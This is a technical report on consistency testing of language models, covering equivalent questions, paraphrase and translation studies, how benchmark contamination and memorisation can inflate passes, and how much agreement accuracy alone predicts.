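# Consistency tests of whether language models understand equivalence, and how memorised answers can pass them

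## What a consistency test asks and what its results can mean

A consistency test puts the same question to a language model in two or more forms and checks whether the answers agree. For example, 47 + 38 and 38 + 47 both equal 85. The order doesn't matter because addition is commutative, meaning that A + B equals B + A for any two numbers. Such pairs are equivalent expressions, which are inputs that differ in form but have the same correct answer because they mean the same thing or denote the same value. A model that answers 85 to one sum and 75 to the other is inconsistent on that pair. Researchers run these tests mainly because the answers might reveal whether the model has any understanding that order makes no difference.

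A language model is a program that continues text, so it answers a question by producing the answer piece by piece. Nobody programs it with rules for addition. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that models such as Claude learn their own strategies for solving problems from large amounts of training data. That data contains a lot of arithmetic, so a model might answer 47 + 38 by working it out, or it might have met "47 + 38 = 85" in training and reproduce the ending. The second method is memorised lookup, which means retrieving a stored answer to a question, or to a close variant, without working it out. A test is contaminated if the training data contains its questions or versions of them.

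Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, describe the standard order of training as pretraining on a large body of text, then fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning matters here because it gives a developer an easy way to put particular answers into a model. They might do this with a few thousand sums, each written in both orders.

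Accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, is a separate measure, and it takes an answer key. Checking for consistency does not, which is much of its appeal. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied it to tasks where nobody can supply a reliable key, and caught a chess engine giving opposite valuations to boards that amounted to the same position. (The two measures are not independent, since a model that is nearly always right will nearly always agree with itself.)

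### Four results for a pair

With an answer key in hand, a pair of equivalent questions can come out in four ways.

1. Both answers are right: 85 and 85. This is what a model that grasps the relation would produce. Several kinds of model that do not grasp it would produce the same thing.
2. Both answers are wrong and identical: 75 and 75. Anyone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 75 in either order, so this may point to a stable but faulty method. It may also come from a model that gives one favourite answer to everything.
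3. Both answers are wrong and different: 75 and 86. This looks like guessing, or like two separate attempts that each went astray. At any rate nothing tied the two forms together.
4. One answer is right and the other wrong: 85 and 75. Here the model could produce the right answer and did not carry it across to the other form. Perhaps it had stored only one of the two orders, or perhaps it slipped.

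Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, came close to measuring how often each of these happens. They ran about 560,000 tests on three models (GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2), mostly checking that an answer stayed put when they paraphrased or lightly altered the text, and they compared the first answer in each pair with a key. In about 53 percent of cases the pair passed and the first answer was right. In about 27 percent the pair passed and the first answer was wrong. Another 11 percent failed with a right first answer, and 10 percent failed with a wrong one. (They had no key for the second answer, so that 10 percent mixes pairs with two wrong answers and pairs where only the second was right.)

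So roughly a third of the passes were on answers that the key counted as wrong. This probably overstates the problem, because in relation extraction, where the model has to name how two things in a text are related, several answers can be correct and the key holds only one. The share of tests that passed with a "wrong" answer was 57 percent on that task. It was 13 percent on judging whether a text is positive or negative, which is still a lot of agreement on mistakes.

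A model can also easily be consistent when it is wrong. Elazar and colleagues asked models to complete factual sentences in several wordings. They included a baseline that ignores the subject and always names the most common answer for that type of fact. It was right 23.1 percent of the time and consistent 100 percent of the time. Trained models can behave the same way. Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Accurate, yet inconsistent?*, fine-tuned a small model called Electra to judge whether two sentences mean the same, then swapped the order of the sentences. The model answered "equivalent" every time, so it scored 100 percent for consistency, but the paper concluded that it could not understand language at all.

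Consistent errors do not seem to become less common in larger models. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 answers to the same unchanged question, in addition to the model's default answer, and looked for cases where every answer was the same wrong one. As model size increased in the Qwen and Llama families, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while errors that repeated held steady or rose slightly. Repeated errors therefore make up a larger share of a bigger model's mistakes. The study did not reword the questions, so its finding applies to reworded pairs only by analogy, but it is a reason to doubt that agreement indicates correctness.

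A model that repeats the same mistake needs a different explanation from one whose mistakes vary. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes a concept that is slightly wrong but internally consistent, such as always dropping the carry in arithmetic, from an incoherent concept, which has conflicting versions of the same idea. The researchers tested for incoherence by checking whether a model's later judgement of its own output matched what it had been asked to generate. Every model they examined showed some incoherence, with scores from 0.02 to 0.64, where 0 means no incoherence and 1 means agreement no better than chance.

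### Three ways to be right both times

Suppose the model answers 85 twice. It could have got there by using the relation. It has the answer to 47 + 38, it treats 38 + 47 as the same sum turned round, and it gives the same answer again. (Putting the larger number first before doing anything else would have the same effect, since both questions then become 47 + 38.)

Or it could have worked out each sum separately, as a pocket calculator does. The calculator adds 7 and 8, carries the 1, adds the tens and shows 85. Given the numbers in the other order, it starts again, and no part of it links the two sums. Its answers agree because both are right and equivalent questions have the same right answer.

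The model could also have memorised both answers as two unrelated entries. This is feasible for small numbers, since the whole numbers from 0 to 99 make only 10,000 ordered pairs, and a model with billions of adjustable values has room for a table of that size. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) drew numbers from a range that runs up to 2 to the power 64, which gives far too many pairs to memorise. That rules out a complete table, but not the possibility that the model works out each answer as a calculator would.

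In all three cases the tester sees "85" and "85". The tester cannot tell from those two answers which route produced them, and a thousand more pairs of the same kind would not help. General knowledge of how models add does not settle the question either, because *Semantic Deception* (2025) reports that researchers have found support both for the view that models generalise and for the view that they use something like a lookup table.

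The same gap appears outside arithmetic. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes a system trained on the facts that Paris is in France and France is in Europe, which correctly answers that Paris is in Europe. According to the paper, it does so because training fitted its stored values until those particular facts lined up, not by applying the rule that if a city is in a country and the country is in a continent, then the city is in the continent. With nothing stored for Kyoto, it cannot answer the same question about Kyoto, Japan and Asia. The paper extends this diagnosis to language models in general, which is a much stronger claim than the example supports. But the example does show why a right answer is weak evidence that a rule produced it.

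If a student has seen an exam paper in advance, a good mark could come from memory or from learning, and new questions on the same material are a far better guide to what the student has learned. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) uses this comparison to explain why its researchers wrote new test material, after finding that the material in earlier studies had been online before the models' training ended. An equivalent form of an old question is new to the model only if it was absent from the training data, though people often treat it as new because it looks different. The sum 38 + 47, for example, is no rarer than 47 + 38, so a model may have seen both.

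### What follows from a pass and from a failure

A model that understands the relation will nearly always give consistent answers, but a model can also give consistent answers without understanding it.

Software engineers have worked with this asymmetry for decades in metamorphic testing, which checks a program by comparing its outputs on related inputs. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, define the relation under test as a necessary condition of the program's correctness, so a violation signals a fault even when nobody knows the right output. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) warns that a pass does not guarantee that the program is correct. Engineers use the method only to check correctness, and it was never meant to determine whether a correct program understands anything.

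Huynh (2026), in *Consistency Without Alignment*, measured a closely related gap by having seven language models play a clue-giving game. The player picks one option from a fixed menu to point to a hidden pair of objects, and the game is small enough to calculate exactly how a random chooser would score. Under each of three scoring rules, every model's choices depended reliably on which objects it saw, giving 21 positive results out of 21. Yet in 8 of the 21, the model's score on what the game was built to measure was statistically indistinguishable from that of a random chooser. In those cases the models were responding to something in the input, but apparently not to what mattered. Huynh extends this conclusion to tests that reorder or rephrase questions. The reasoning carries over, because a model can respond reliably to its input without responding to the right thing in it. But the 21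 positive results don't test this extension, since they record whether choices varied with the objects, not whether answers agreed across two forms of one question. Huynh did measure consistency under reordering in a version of the game with labelled options, but it was no better than chance, so there was no high agreement to explain.

Failures are more informative, though a single one may be noise. A person who knows that order makes no difference in addition can still get one of two sums wrong. Models usually choose each piece of text partly at random, and Zheng and colleagues point out that answers can vary even with that randomness switched off, because of details of software and hardware. Cho and colleagues ran each of their roughly 99,000 failed tests nine more times. Only 28 percent failed on all ten runs, while 62 percent failed on six or more. Most failures were therefore more than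 flukes, but a tester who ran each pair once could not have told which.

A failure can also come from the test itself. When the same researchers checked 967 failures by hand, they judged 62 percent to be real faults in the model. In many of the others, the rewording had changed the question. For example, one automatic misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul", which could reasonably lead a model to answer differently. Addition is a good starting point because swapping the numbers in a sum gives an exactly equivalent question, and the answers are easy to compare.

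### Which sense of consistency

"Consistency" has no agreed definition, so anyone comparing results across papers has to check what the word means in each. In *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed work from 2019 onwards and found many narrow definitions, some of which contradict one another.

The most common definition of consistency, used by Elazar and colleagues, is giving the same answer to questions that mean the same thing. A broader definition requires that a model never contradict itself. Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2022) start from the broader definition in *BECEL* and divide it into types. Semantic consistency means making the same decision on texts with the same meaning. Logical consistency means respecting logical properties, such as changing the answer when a negation reverses the meaning, or keeping it when two inputs trade places,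 which they write f(x, y) = f(y, x). Giving the same answer to 47 + 38 and 38 + 47 is an example of both. Factual consistency means agreeing with known facts and the given context, which is very close to accuracy.

Questions can also be logically related without being equivalent. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) gives the example of a model that rates "a person breathing" as plausible and "a dentist breathing" as implausible. These judgements conflict because a dentist is a person. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) tests such relations using the probabilities that models assign to connected statements, and reports that larger models are not always more consistent.

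A further split concerns wrong answers. Elazar and colleagues measure correctness separately, so a model can be consistent and wrong. Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *CAT*, define the response consistency of a question as the share of its variants that the model answers correctly, which makes agreement on a wrong answer worth nothing. The two definitions score the four results quite differently:

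| Answers to 47 + 38 and 38 + 47 | Same answer (Elazar and colleagues) | Share of variants right (Cavalin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 85 and 85 | consistent | 1 |
| 75 and 75 | consistent | 0 |
| 75 and 86 | inconsistent | 0 |
| 85 and 75 | inconsistent | 0.5 |

From here on, consistency means giving the same answer to equivalent expressions, whether that answer is right or wrong. Accuracy is reported separately, which keeps 75 and 75 visible as a distinct result. This definition excludes repeated runs of one unchanged question, since those measure how steady a model is rather than how it treats two forms.

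### What counts as grasping the relation

"Grasp" also needs a definition, or the argument becomes one about words. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), a philosophical paper, observes that memorisation is no obstacle if representing something only means carrying information about it, but may well be one if representing something requires a robust model of the world. A table of sums meets the weaker standard.

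This report uses a stricter working definition, in which grasping a relation means applying it to unseen cases. A model grasps commutativity to the extent that it applies its answer for A + B to B + A when it has not seen B + A before. Yan and colleagues require more for "true grasp". A model must both maintain its performance and respect properties such as commutativity under new conditions, including sums written in unfamiliar symbols. The narrower definition separates knowledge about order from skill at adding, since a child may be sure that order makes no difference and still be bad at carrying. It also allows for degrees, since a model might apply commutativity to two-digit numbers but not to twelve-digit ones.

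Using sums the model hasn't seen rules out memorised answers, but the model could still calculate them, as a calculator does, without understanding equivalence. To separate understanding from calculation, a test needs a case the model can't calculate. Suppose a tester invents an operation ★, says that order makes no difference to it, adds that 47 ★ 38 is 12, and asks for 38 ★ 47. The model can't calculate the answer or look it up among ordinary sums, so it has to use the rule that order makes no difference.

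Small models can apparently learn commutativity in something like this sense. *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2024) describes models trained on examples from simple algebraic systems. With 3,000 examples from a system of seven elements, a model got every training example right but did poorly on new ones that called for commutativity, as we would expect if it had memorised the answers. With more examples, though still far fewer than the 46,656 possible sums of six terms, the models also handled new orderings.

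## How equivalent questions are made and what rewording experiments found

Unlike sums, most questions have no simple swap that is certain to preserve the answer, so someone has to write a second version and check that its correct answer is the same. An edit that keeps the correct answer the same is called an answer-preserving change.

### Ways of changing a question

The most common way to make an equivalent question is to paraphrase the original. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini write several paraphrases of each question. To vary them, they gave it a hint each time, such as to reorder the clauses, use a safe synonym or adopt a casual tone.

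Translating a question changes nearly every word. It also tests a second skill, so a model that gets the question wrong in Swedish may just be bad at Swedish.

The model under test can also write the new version itself. In *From Form(s) to Meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) had GPT-3.5 produce its own paraphrases and translations. A model might reasonably interpret someone else's paraphrase slightly differently from the original, but that is a weaker explanation for inconsistent answers when the model wrote the paraphrase. With existing reference translations instead of its own, GPT-3.5 was less consistent in six of seven comparisons, but by at most 5.2 percentage points. The method requires a model that can paraphrase. On a reading comprehension test, GPT-3.5 sometimes ignored the passage or answered the question instead of rewording it, so the researchers dropped those paraphrases.

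In mathematics, a tester can keep a problem's wording and replace its numbers with expressions of equal value. Negi, Puccetti and Esuli (2026), in *GSM-Identity*, did this to GSM8K, a widely used set of school-level word problems. For example, "12 eggs" might become "3 × 4 eggs". *GSM-Identity* tested models with 7 to 72 billion parameters (the values adjusted during training). Models specialised in mathematics kept most of their original score, while general-purpose models lost a significant part of theirs. Models of around 7 billion parameters did about as well as people on the altered problems, and those above 70 billion did better than people.

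The researchers present this as a way to distinguish reasoning from memorisation. However, the altered problem is also harder, since the model has to work out the expression before answering the original question. A lower score may reflect that extra step. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* applies a related method to competition-level problems, varying both their wording and their parameters.

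A program that follows fixed rules can do some of this work. *MAMUT (2025)* describes one that rewrites formulas, for instance by replacing every x with another letter. But the letter i sometimes stands for the imaginary unit, the square root of −1, and renaming it like any other variable would then change the formula's meaning.

### Checking that the answer is still the same

Faghih and colleagues put each paraphrase through several checks. They first measured word overlap, the share of the shorter text's words that also appear in the other, and kept only paraphrases below 0.8. This removes paraphrases worded too much like the original to test anything, but it doesn't check whether the meaning is the same.

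Next, GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the two questions asked for exactly the same information. A smaller model then tested for entailment in both directions, meaning that each text follows from the other. A test in only one direction could miss a lost detail, because "a dog barked" follows from "a small dog barked" but not the other way round.

Finally, five people reviewed about 1,250 pairs. They agreed with the automatic checks on 92.4 percent of the GSM8K pairs and 98.0 percent of the pairs from a set of factual questions. Even a low error rate per pair can affect many questions when each question has several versions. GSM8K questions had an average of 8.4 paraphrases each. If 5 percent of paraphrases were faulty and the faults fell at random, about 35 percent of the questions would have at least one faulty version.

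Model judges also disagree with one another. Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026), in *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, made pairs of equivalent maths problems to train search models that look for restatements of a given problem. In one set, a language model rewrote each problem and a model judge approved 95.8 percent of the results. When a judge from another company rechecked the approved pairs, it accepted only 86 percent of those that were supposed to be equivalent. In the other set, a computer algebra program proved that each altered formula was equal to the original, and a manual check of 20 records found no errors. However, this method changes only the formula, not the surrounding prose.

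The same study found a less obvious problem with machine-written paraphrases. On the easiest part of a benchmark whose restatements came from a language model, search models trained on machine-written pairs led the others by 45 percentage points. Their lead was only 10 points on real olympiad problems that different countries had printed in different languages. Much of the advantage apparently came from learning what machine rewriting looks like. The study tested search models, not models that answer questions, but the result is a reason to be careful with any test whose paraphrases were all written by a single model.

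Scoring can go wrong even when the paraphrase is perfect. Ohmer and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for 500 sums, each in two English wordings, and recorded five disagreements. In three of the five, the model had given the same number both times, once in digits and once in words ("237" and "Two hundred thirty-seven"). Faghih and colleagues guarded against this in mathematics by treating forms such as 0.25 and 1/4 as identical. For factual questions, they had four models grade each answer and accepted a grade only if at least three agreed.

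Answers can also differ because models choose words partly at random. Ohmer and colleagues kept a little of this randomness and measured its effect by asking every question twice in exactly the same words. For questions about Olympic downhill medallists, the two answers matched only 88.9 percent of the time. Without that baseline, they might have blamed the rewording for all the disagreement they found. Faghih and colleagues switched the randomness off, which removes most of the problem.

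### Early tests

In 2020, Ribeiro and colleagues gave this kind of check a standard form with CheckList, a method for testing language software. It includes invariance tests, which change the input in ways that should not change the output. A year later, Elazar and colleagues published ParaRel, a set of 328 sentence patterns covering 38 types of fact. For example, "Seinfeld originally aired on ___" and "Seinfeld premiered on ___" use two patterns for the same type of fact.

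The researchers compiled the patterns largely by hand. They started with one existing pattern per type, added the correct ones from an automatically built collection, searched Wikipedia for more and wrote others themselves. Two further experts then corrected the list and removed any pattern they could not agree on. Finally, graduate students judged 156 pairs that were meant to be paraphrases and 61 that were not, and agreed with the intended label 95.5 and 98.3 percent of the time, respectively. For the consistency scores, the researchers used only facts with a single right answer, because a model asked twice for a country bordering Greece could correctly answer Albania one time and Bulgaria the other.

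The models were BERT and its relatives, which fill in a missing word and are much weaker than current chatbots. The best of them, BERT-large, gave the same answer to both wordings in 61.1 percent of pairs. It got 48.1 percent of facts right in the original wording, but only 29.5 percent right in every wording. The models chose from a list of suitable answers, such as cities for a question about a birthplace, which made the task easier. BERT-large was more consistent on facts it got right in at least one wording (65.2 percent) than on facts it never got right (48.1 percent).

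### Frege's distinction and the tests of GPT-3.5

Ohmer and colleagues base the link between consistency and understanding on the work of the philosopher Gottlob Frege. In 1892 Frege pointed out that "the morning star is the evening star" is more informative than "the morning star is the morning star", even though both names refer to Venus. This would be impossible if a name's meaning were only the thing it stands for, so Frege separated an expression's reference, which is that thing, from its sense, which is the way the expression presents it.

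"Two plus two" and "the sum of two and two" are likewise two ways of presenting the same number. Someone who connects both expressions to that number should give the same answer whichever one they hear. Language models learn mostly from text and have no direct contact with the things the text describes, so Ohmer and colleagues used consistency to test whether a model has still connected different expressions for the same thing.

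Frege's example also shows how the test could mislead. A person may understand both names perfectly well and not know that they belong to one planet. That person would give inconsistent answers about Venus because of a gap in their astronomy, not in their English. Having the model write the second version deals with much of this difficulty, since a model that offers one question as a paraphrase of another has in effect treated them as equivalent. (The researchers admit that they use "sense" loosely, because Frege would have said that some paraphrases share a sense.)

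They collected GPT-3.5's answers to a set of English questions, then had it paraphrase the questions or translate them into German, Italian, Dutch or Swedish. They collected its answers to the new versions and counted how often these matched the originals. Some questions were about simple facts, and others came from established tests of language understanding. Selected results are below, in percent.

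| Task | Same English wording twice | English paraphrase | Least consistent translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an Olympic downhill medallist | 88.9 | 61.5 | 59.8 |
| Give a writer's year of birth | 87.1 | 82.7 | 77.3 |
| Name the city of a company's headquarters | 97.4 | 91.2 | 84.8 |
| Judge whether two sentences mean the same | 95.2 | 76.5 | 67.9 |
| Judge whether one sentence follows from another | 96.0 | 56.3 | 51.2 |
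| Choose the more plausible of two alternatives | 96.8 | 85.2 | 85.8 |

Rewording lowered consistency on every task in the table, by anything from 4 to 40 points for English paraphrases. Accuracy in the two wordings could be much closer than that. On the downhill question it was 37.6 percent for the original and 31.6 percent for the paraphrase, while almost 40 percent of the answers changed, usually to the name of another medallist. (These figures are not corrected for the agreement that accuracy produces by itself, which the next section covers.)

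The most striking result was on addition, with the numbers written out as words. GPT-3.5 got 99.4 percent of the sums right in English, 45.2 percent in German and 19.2 percent in Swedish. Poor translation cannot explain the German result, since the model had translated both numbers correctly in 99.6 percent of the sums. It could translate the numbers into German and it could add in English, but it could not reliably combine the two skills. It had little opportunity to do so because it was told to reply with only the number. The researchers left addition out of their consistency results because nearly every English answer was right, so consistency with English just measures accuracy in the other language.

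They then tried to find out whether the inconsistency came from misunderstanding the reworded task or from understanding it but failing to carry it out on reworded material. They changed only the instruction in one experiment and only the material in another. On the reading comprehension test, translating the instruction left about 94 percent of answers unchanged, while translating the passage and question left 83 to 87 percent unchanged, so the inconsistency came mostly from carrying out the task. The pattern was reversed when models judged whether one sentence follows from another. Changing the sentences left 87 to 89 percent of answers unchanged, but changing the instruction left only 58 to 82 percent unchanged.

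The researchers attribute that result to a complicated instruction, which is plausible, but a change in meaning probably contributed. The original instruction asked whether the premise "entails" the hypothesis. GPT-3.5's paraphrase asked whether the two were related and whether the premise "supports" the hypothesis, which is a weaker condition, so a model that followed both instructions carefully would sometimes give different answers. The paraphrase also raised accuracy from 43.7 to 53.5 percent. The low figure for English paraphrases on this task is therefore poor evidence that GPT-3.5 failed to recognise an equivalent question.

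Two other findings do suggest that GPT-3.5's knowledge depended on wording. It was more consistent when its English answer was right than when it was wrong. We would expect this if it had often learned the right answer separately in each language, because it would be less likely to learn the same mistake twice. It also tended to do better when the language of the question matched the subject, which should not have mattered if it had stored each fact independently of language. For example, it did nearly 4 percent better on Dutch writers when asked in Dutch than it did on average across the languages.

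### Same Question, Different Answers

In July 2026, Faghih and colleagues carried out a broader study of 13 models on two benchmarks of factual questions (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two of mathematics (GSM8K and MATH-500). The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, two versions of Llama with 8 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion, and six sizes of Qwen 3 from 0.6 to 32 billion. The researchers graded each answer as correct or incorrect or, on the factual questions, as declining to answer. One model's results, in percent, illustrate their main measures.

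| Measure | What it counts | GPT-4.1 on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | Right answers to the original wording | 94.0 |
| Average accuracy | Right answers over all the wordings | 89.7 |
| Majority accuracy | Questions for which "correct" is the most common grade | 93.6 |
| Mismatch rate | Questions whose original grade differs from the most common one | 3.1 |
| Conflict rate | Questions with at least two different grades | 15.1 |
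| Reliable capability | Questions answered correctly in every wording | 70.0 |

Across all the models and benchmarks, rewording usually changed average accuracy by 0 to 5 points, and never by more than 7.3. The highest mismatch rate was 23 percent and the highest conflict rate was 47 percent, both for the smallest model, Qwen 3 with 0.6 billion parameters. The 23 percent comes from a sample of no more than 152 MATH-500 problems. On GSM8K, the mismatch rate fell from 17.7 percent for that model to 4.1 percent for the 32-billion-parameter version.

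The reported conflict rates seem too low. GPT-4.1 answered 94 percent of the GSM8K questions correctly in the original wording and 70 percent correctly in every wording, so at least 24 percent must have received both a correct and an incorrect grade. The reported rate is 15 percent. The paper's more detailed tables give higher rates that fit the other figures, and for the smallest Qwen model on GSM8K they imply a conflict rate of about 65 percent.

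Average accuracy can stay steady while individual answers change, because gains and losses cancel out. GPT-4.1's results on 970 GSM8K questions imply that about 17 went from right in the original wording to wrong by majority across the rewordings, while about 13 went the other way. Accuracy therefore changed by only 4 questions, although the grades mismatched on 30. In the most extreme case, Qwen 3 with 1.7 billion parameters had the same accuracy on TruthfulQA in the original wording and by majority, yet its grade changed on 23 percent of questions. Some of these changes don't involve a right answer, since moving from a wrong answer to a refusal also counts. The smallest Qwen model, for example, got nothing right on SimpleQA and still had a mismatch rate of 9 percent.

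To check how much of this instability came from faulty paraphrases, the researchers repeated the GSM8K test with only the paraphrases that GPT-5 had also approved. The smallest Qwen model's mismatch rate changed little, from 17.7 to 18.8 percent, so its instability looks real. But GPT-4.1's rate fell from 3.1 to 2.0 percent, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 2.7 to 1.35 percent. A substantial part of the stronger models' small instability may therefore have come from faulty paraphrases.

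Letting a model reason at length before answering usually helped. With reasoning on, the largest Qwen model solved 93.6 percent of MATH-500 problems in every wording, compared with 76.7 percent without it. But on SimpleQA, its mismatch rate rose from 15.0 to 20.5 percent. This makes some sense, because reasoning can help a model work out a sum but not recall an obscure fact it never learned.

The researchers also counted the questions that a model answered correctly in at least one wording, which they call its latent capability. In some cases it was 30 points above original accuracy. They argue that even one correct answer shows the model has the knowledge, because a lucky guess is very unlikely when the model can write any answer. This is reasonable for the name of a capital city but less convincing for a calculation, where a model with an unreliable method will get some attempts right.

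They tried to use this latent knowledge by having models paraphrase a SimpleQA question before answering it. Six of seven models gave more correct answers. But while GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 percent, its wrong answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 percent, because it declined to answer much less often. GPT-4.1's correct answers rose by 2.4 points with almost no increase in wrong answers, which is better evidence that paraphrasing helped.

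### Whether a drop after rewording shows memorisation

A model that has memorised a benchmark should do worse when the questions are reworded, so researchers often treat such a drop as a sign of contamination. Faghih and colleagues object that rewording also turns some wrong answers into right ones, which memory of the original wording cannot explain. Sensitivity to wording can also turn right answers into wrong ones, producing results that look like contamination.

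This shows that memorisation is not the whole explanation, but it does not rule memorisation out. If wording affected answers purely at random, the original version would have no advantage on average. On GSM8K it had an advantage for all 13 models, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. Memorised questions could cause that, and so could a few faulty paraphrases. The second explanation seems to fit better here, because majority accuracy fell by much less, and for GPT-3.5 it rose. A model that knew only the original wording would fail on most of the paraphrases and lose the majority as well. (The absence of a drop would not prove much either, since a model may have trained on paraphrases.)

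Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, were more inclined to suspect contamination. They tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, with five paraphrases of each question. On MMLU, 28 of the models did worse on the reworded questions, 5 did about the same and 1 improved. More models tended to do worse on older benchmarks, which have had more time to get into training data. With only six benchmarks, this trend was not statistically significant, and the researchers call their explanation a conjecture.

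On average, the 34 models gave the same answer to all six wordings for about 70 to 85 percent of questions. This probably overstates their consistency, because the six weakest models may have always chosen the same option. Those six had almost identical scores on every benchmark, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, which fits that explanation. If so, they were perfectly consistent, and the other 28 models averaged roughly 64 to 82 percent. More generally, the researchers found that among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate, while among larger models consistency and accuracy rose together.

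Lunardi and colleagues' finding that 15 to 30 percent of questions got more than one answer is not directly comparable with Faghih and colleagues' conflict rates, because the two studies measured different things. Lunardi and colleagues measured whether the model gives the same answer each time, right or wrong. Faghih and colleagues' conflict rates are closer to a measure of whether the model is right on both versions or wrong on both. If a model gives two wrong answers, 75 to one version of a sum and 86 to the other, it disagrees with itself by the first measure but agrees by the second. Lunardi and colleagues had also not yet checked their paraphrases by hand, so changes in meaning may have lowered the agreement they measured.

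Neither study shows how consistent the best current models are. The newest model Faghih and colleagues tested was GPT-OSS 20B, an open model reported only in the paper's appendix. It answered 94.0 percent of GSM8K questions correctly in the original wording and 66.9 percent correctly in every wording, similar to GPT-4.1's results. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than any model tested. Consistency mostly improved with model size and longer reasoning, so newer models may well do better on the same questions.

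### Equivalent equations with different emphasis

People do not always treat equivalent forms as interchangeable, so perhaps we should not expect models to. In *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math*, Boguraev, Lipkin and colleagues (2024) point out that a writer who chooses 3(x + 3) over 3x + 9 is telling the reader something. Children find □ = 2 + 4 harder than 2 + 4 = □, and even expert mathematicians read the two sides of an equation differently.

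Boguraev and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o is sensitive to which side of an equation comes first. It wrote word problems for pairs of equations that differed only in that order, then tried to recover the equation from each problem. For 4 + 3x = 9x − 2, one problem is about Sally, who has 4 candies and gets 3 more for each of her stickers. For 9x − 2 = 4 + 3x, the problem starts with Alex, who has nine packs of trading cards and gives away 2 cards. Over 1,000 pairs, GPT-4o recovered the equation in its original order 52 percent of the time and in the reverse order only 0.2 percent of the time, so the order had evidently affected the stories. The researchers argue that such sensitivity is often a useful response to what the writer meant to emphasise, and that others are too quick to treat it as a weakness.

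This is a good objection to a test that compares explanations or word problems, because a model could recognise that two equations are equivalent and still have reason to describe them differently. It is much weaker against a test that compares answers. Boguraev and colleagues themselves note that 5 + x = 7, 7 − 5 = x and a story about seven frogs on a log all involve the same calculation. Sally's problem and Alex's problem differ in emphasis, but x is 1 in both, so a model that gives two different values must have at least one wrong.

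## How much agreement accuracy alone produces

An agreement rate means little until we know how often a model's answers to the two forms of a question would match if it answered each form independently with the same accuracy.

Let A be the model's accuracy as a fraction, and assume that it is the same on both forms. Assume too that the answers are independent, so that getting one form right makes the model no more likely to get the other right. It is then right on both forms with probability A × A and wrong on both with probability (1 − A) × (1 − A). Adding these gives agreement in correctness, the probability that the model is right on both forms or wrong on both:

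A² + (1 − A)²

A model that answers the two forms independently, with 95 percent accuracy on each, would still get both right or both wrong on 90.5 percent of pairs (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905). This agreement is 68 percent at 80 percent accuracy and reaches its minimum of 50 percent at 50 percent accuracy. At 5 percent accuracy it is 90.5 percent again, because the two squares swap places.

The formula holds for any equivalent questions, including swapped sums, and it extends to more than two forms. The chance of being right on all of n independent forms is A to the power n. In Faghih and colleagues' results for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, the model was right on 89.7 percent of wordings, and each question had an average of 9.4 wordings (the original and 8.4 paraphrases). If its answers were independent, it would have been right on every wording of roughly 36 percent of the questions. It was actually right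 on every wording of 70 percent, nearly twice as many.

### Limits that hold without independence

Accuracy guarantees a minimum level of agreement even if errors on the two forms are not independent. If a model gets 5 percent of questions wrong in each form, its errors affect at most 10 percent of pairs, which happens when no pair contains two errors. Both answers are therefore right in at least 90 percent of pairs. In general, if accuracy on each form is A, the fraction of pairs with both answers right is at least 2A − 1. At 99 percent accuracy, agreement must be between 98 and 100 percent, so running the test adds very little. The test is much more informative at 80 percent accuracy, where agreement can be as low as 60 percent.

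A gap in accuracy between the two forms also limits how high agreement can be. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) makes this point about two classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories, but it applies equally to one model tested on two forms. GPT-3.5 got 99.4 percent of Ohmer and colleagues' sums right in English and 45.2 percent in German, so its agreement in correctness had to lie between 44.6 and 45.8 percent, however it produced its answers.

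When accuracy is too low to force agreement, a model can be less consistent than independent answers would be. Jang and colleagues also fine-tuned models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then swapped the order of the two labelled sentences. On a small set of such questions called RTE, the model RoBERTa-large was 74.7 percent accurate. At that accuracy, independent answers would agree about 62 percent of the time, and the model's answers agreed 59.6 percent of the time. Five people who answered a sample of the questions were only slightly more accurate, at 79.3 percent, but were 94 percent consistent. GPT-2 large gave the same answer to both versions in only 40.1 percent of pairs. With two possible answers, coin tosses would agree half the time, so the swap was evidently pushing the model from one answer to the other.

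### Matching answers and lucky guesses

Agreement in correctness counts any two wrong answers as a match, so a very bad model can score as high as a very good one. Same-answer agreement, the probability that the model gives the same answer to both forms, removes this symmetry because two different wrong answers don't match. If a question is open-ended and independent errors never coincide, only pairs of right answers match, so same-answer agreement is A², where A is the model's accuracy. For a model with 5 percent accuracy, that is 0.25 percent.

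Multiple-choice questions fall in between, because two wrong answers can match by luck. If a question has k options and errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, same-answer agreement is A² + (1 − A)² / (k − 1). With two options, this equals agreement in correctness, because there is only one wrong answer. The percentages below assume independent answers.

| Accuracy | Agreement in correctness | Same answer, four options | Same answer, errors never coincide |
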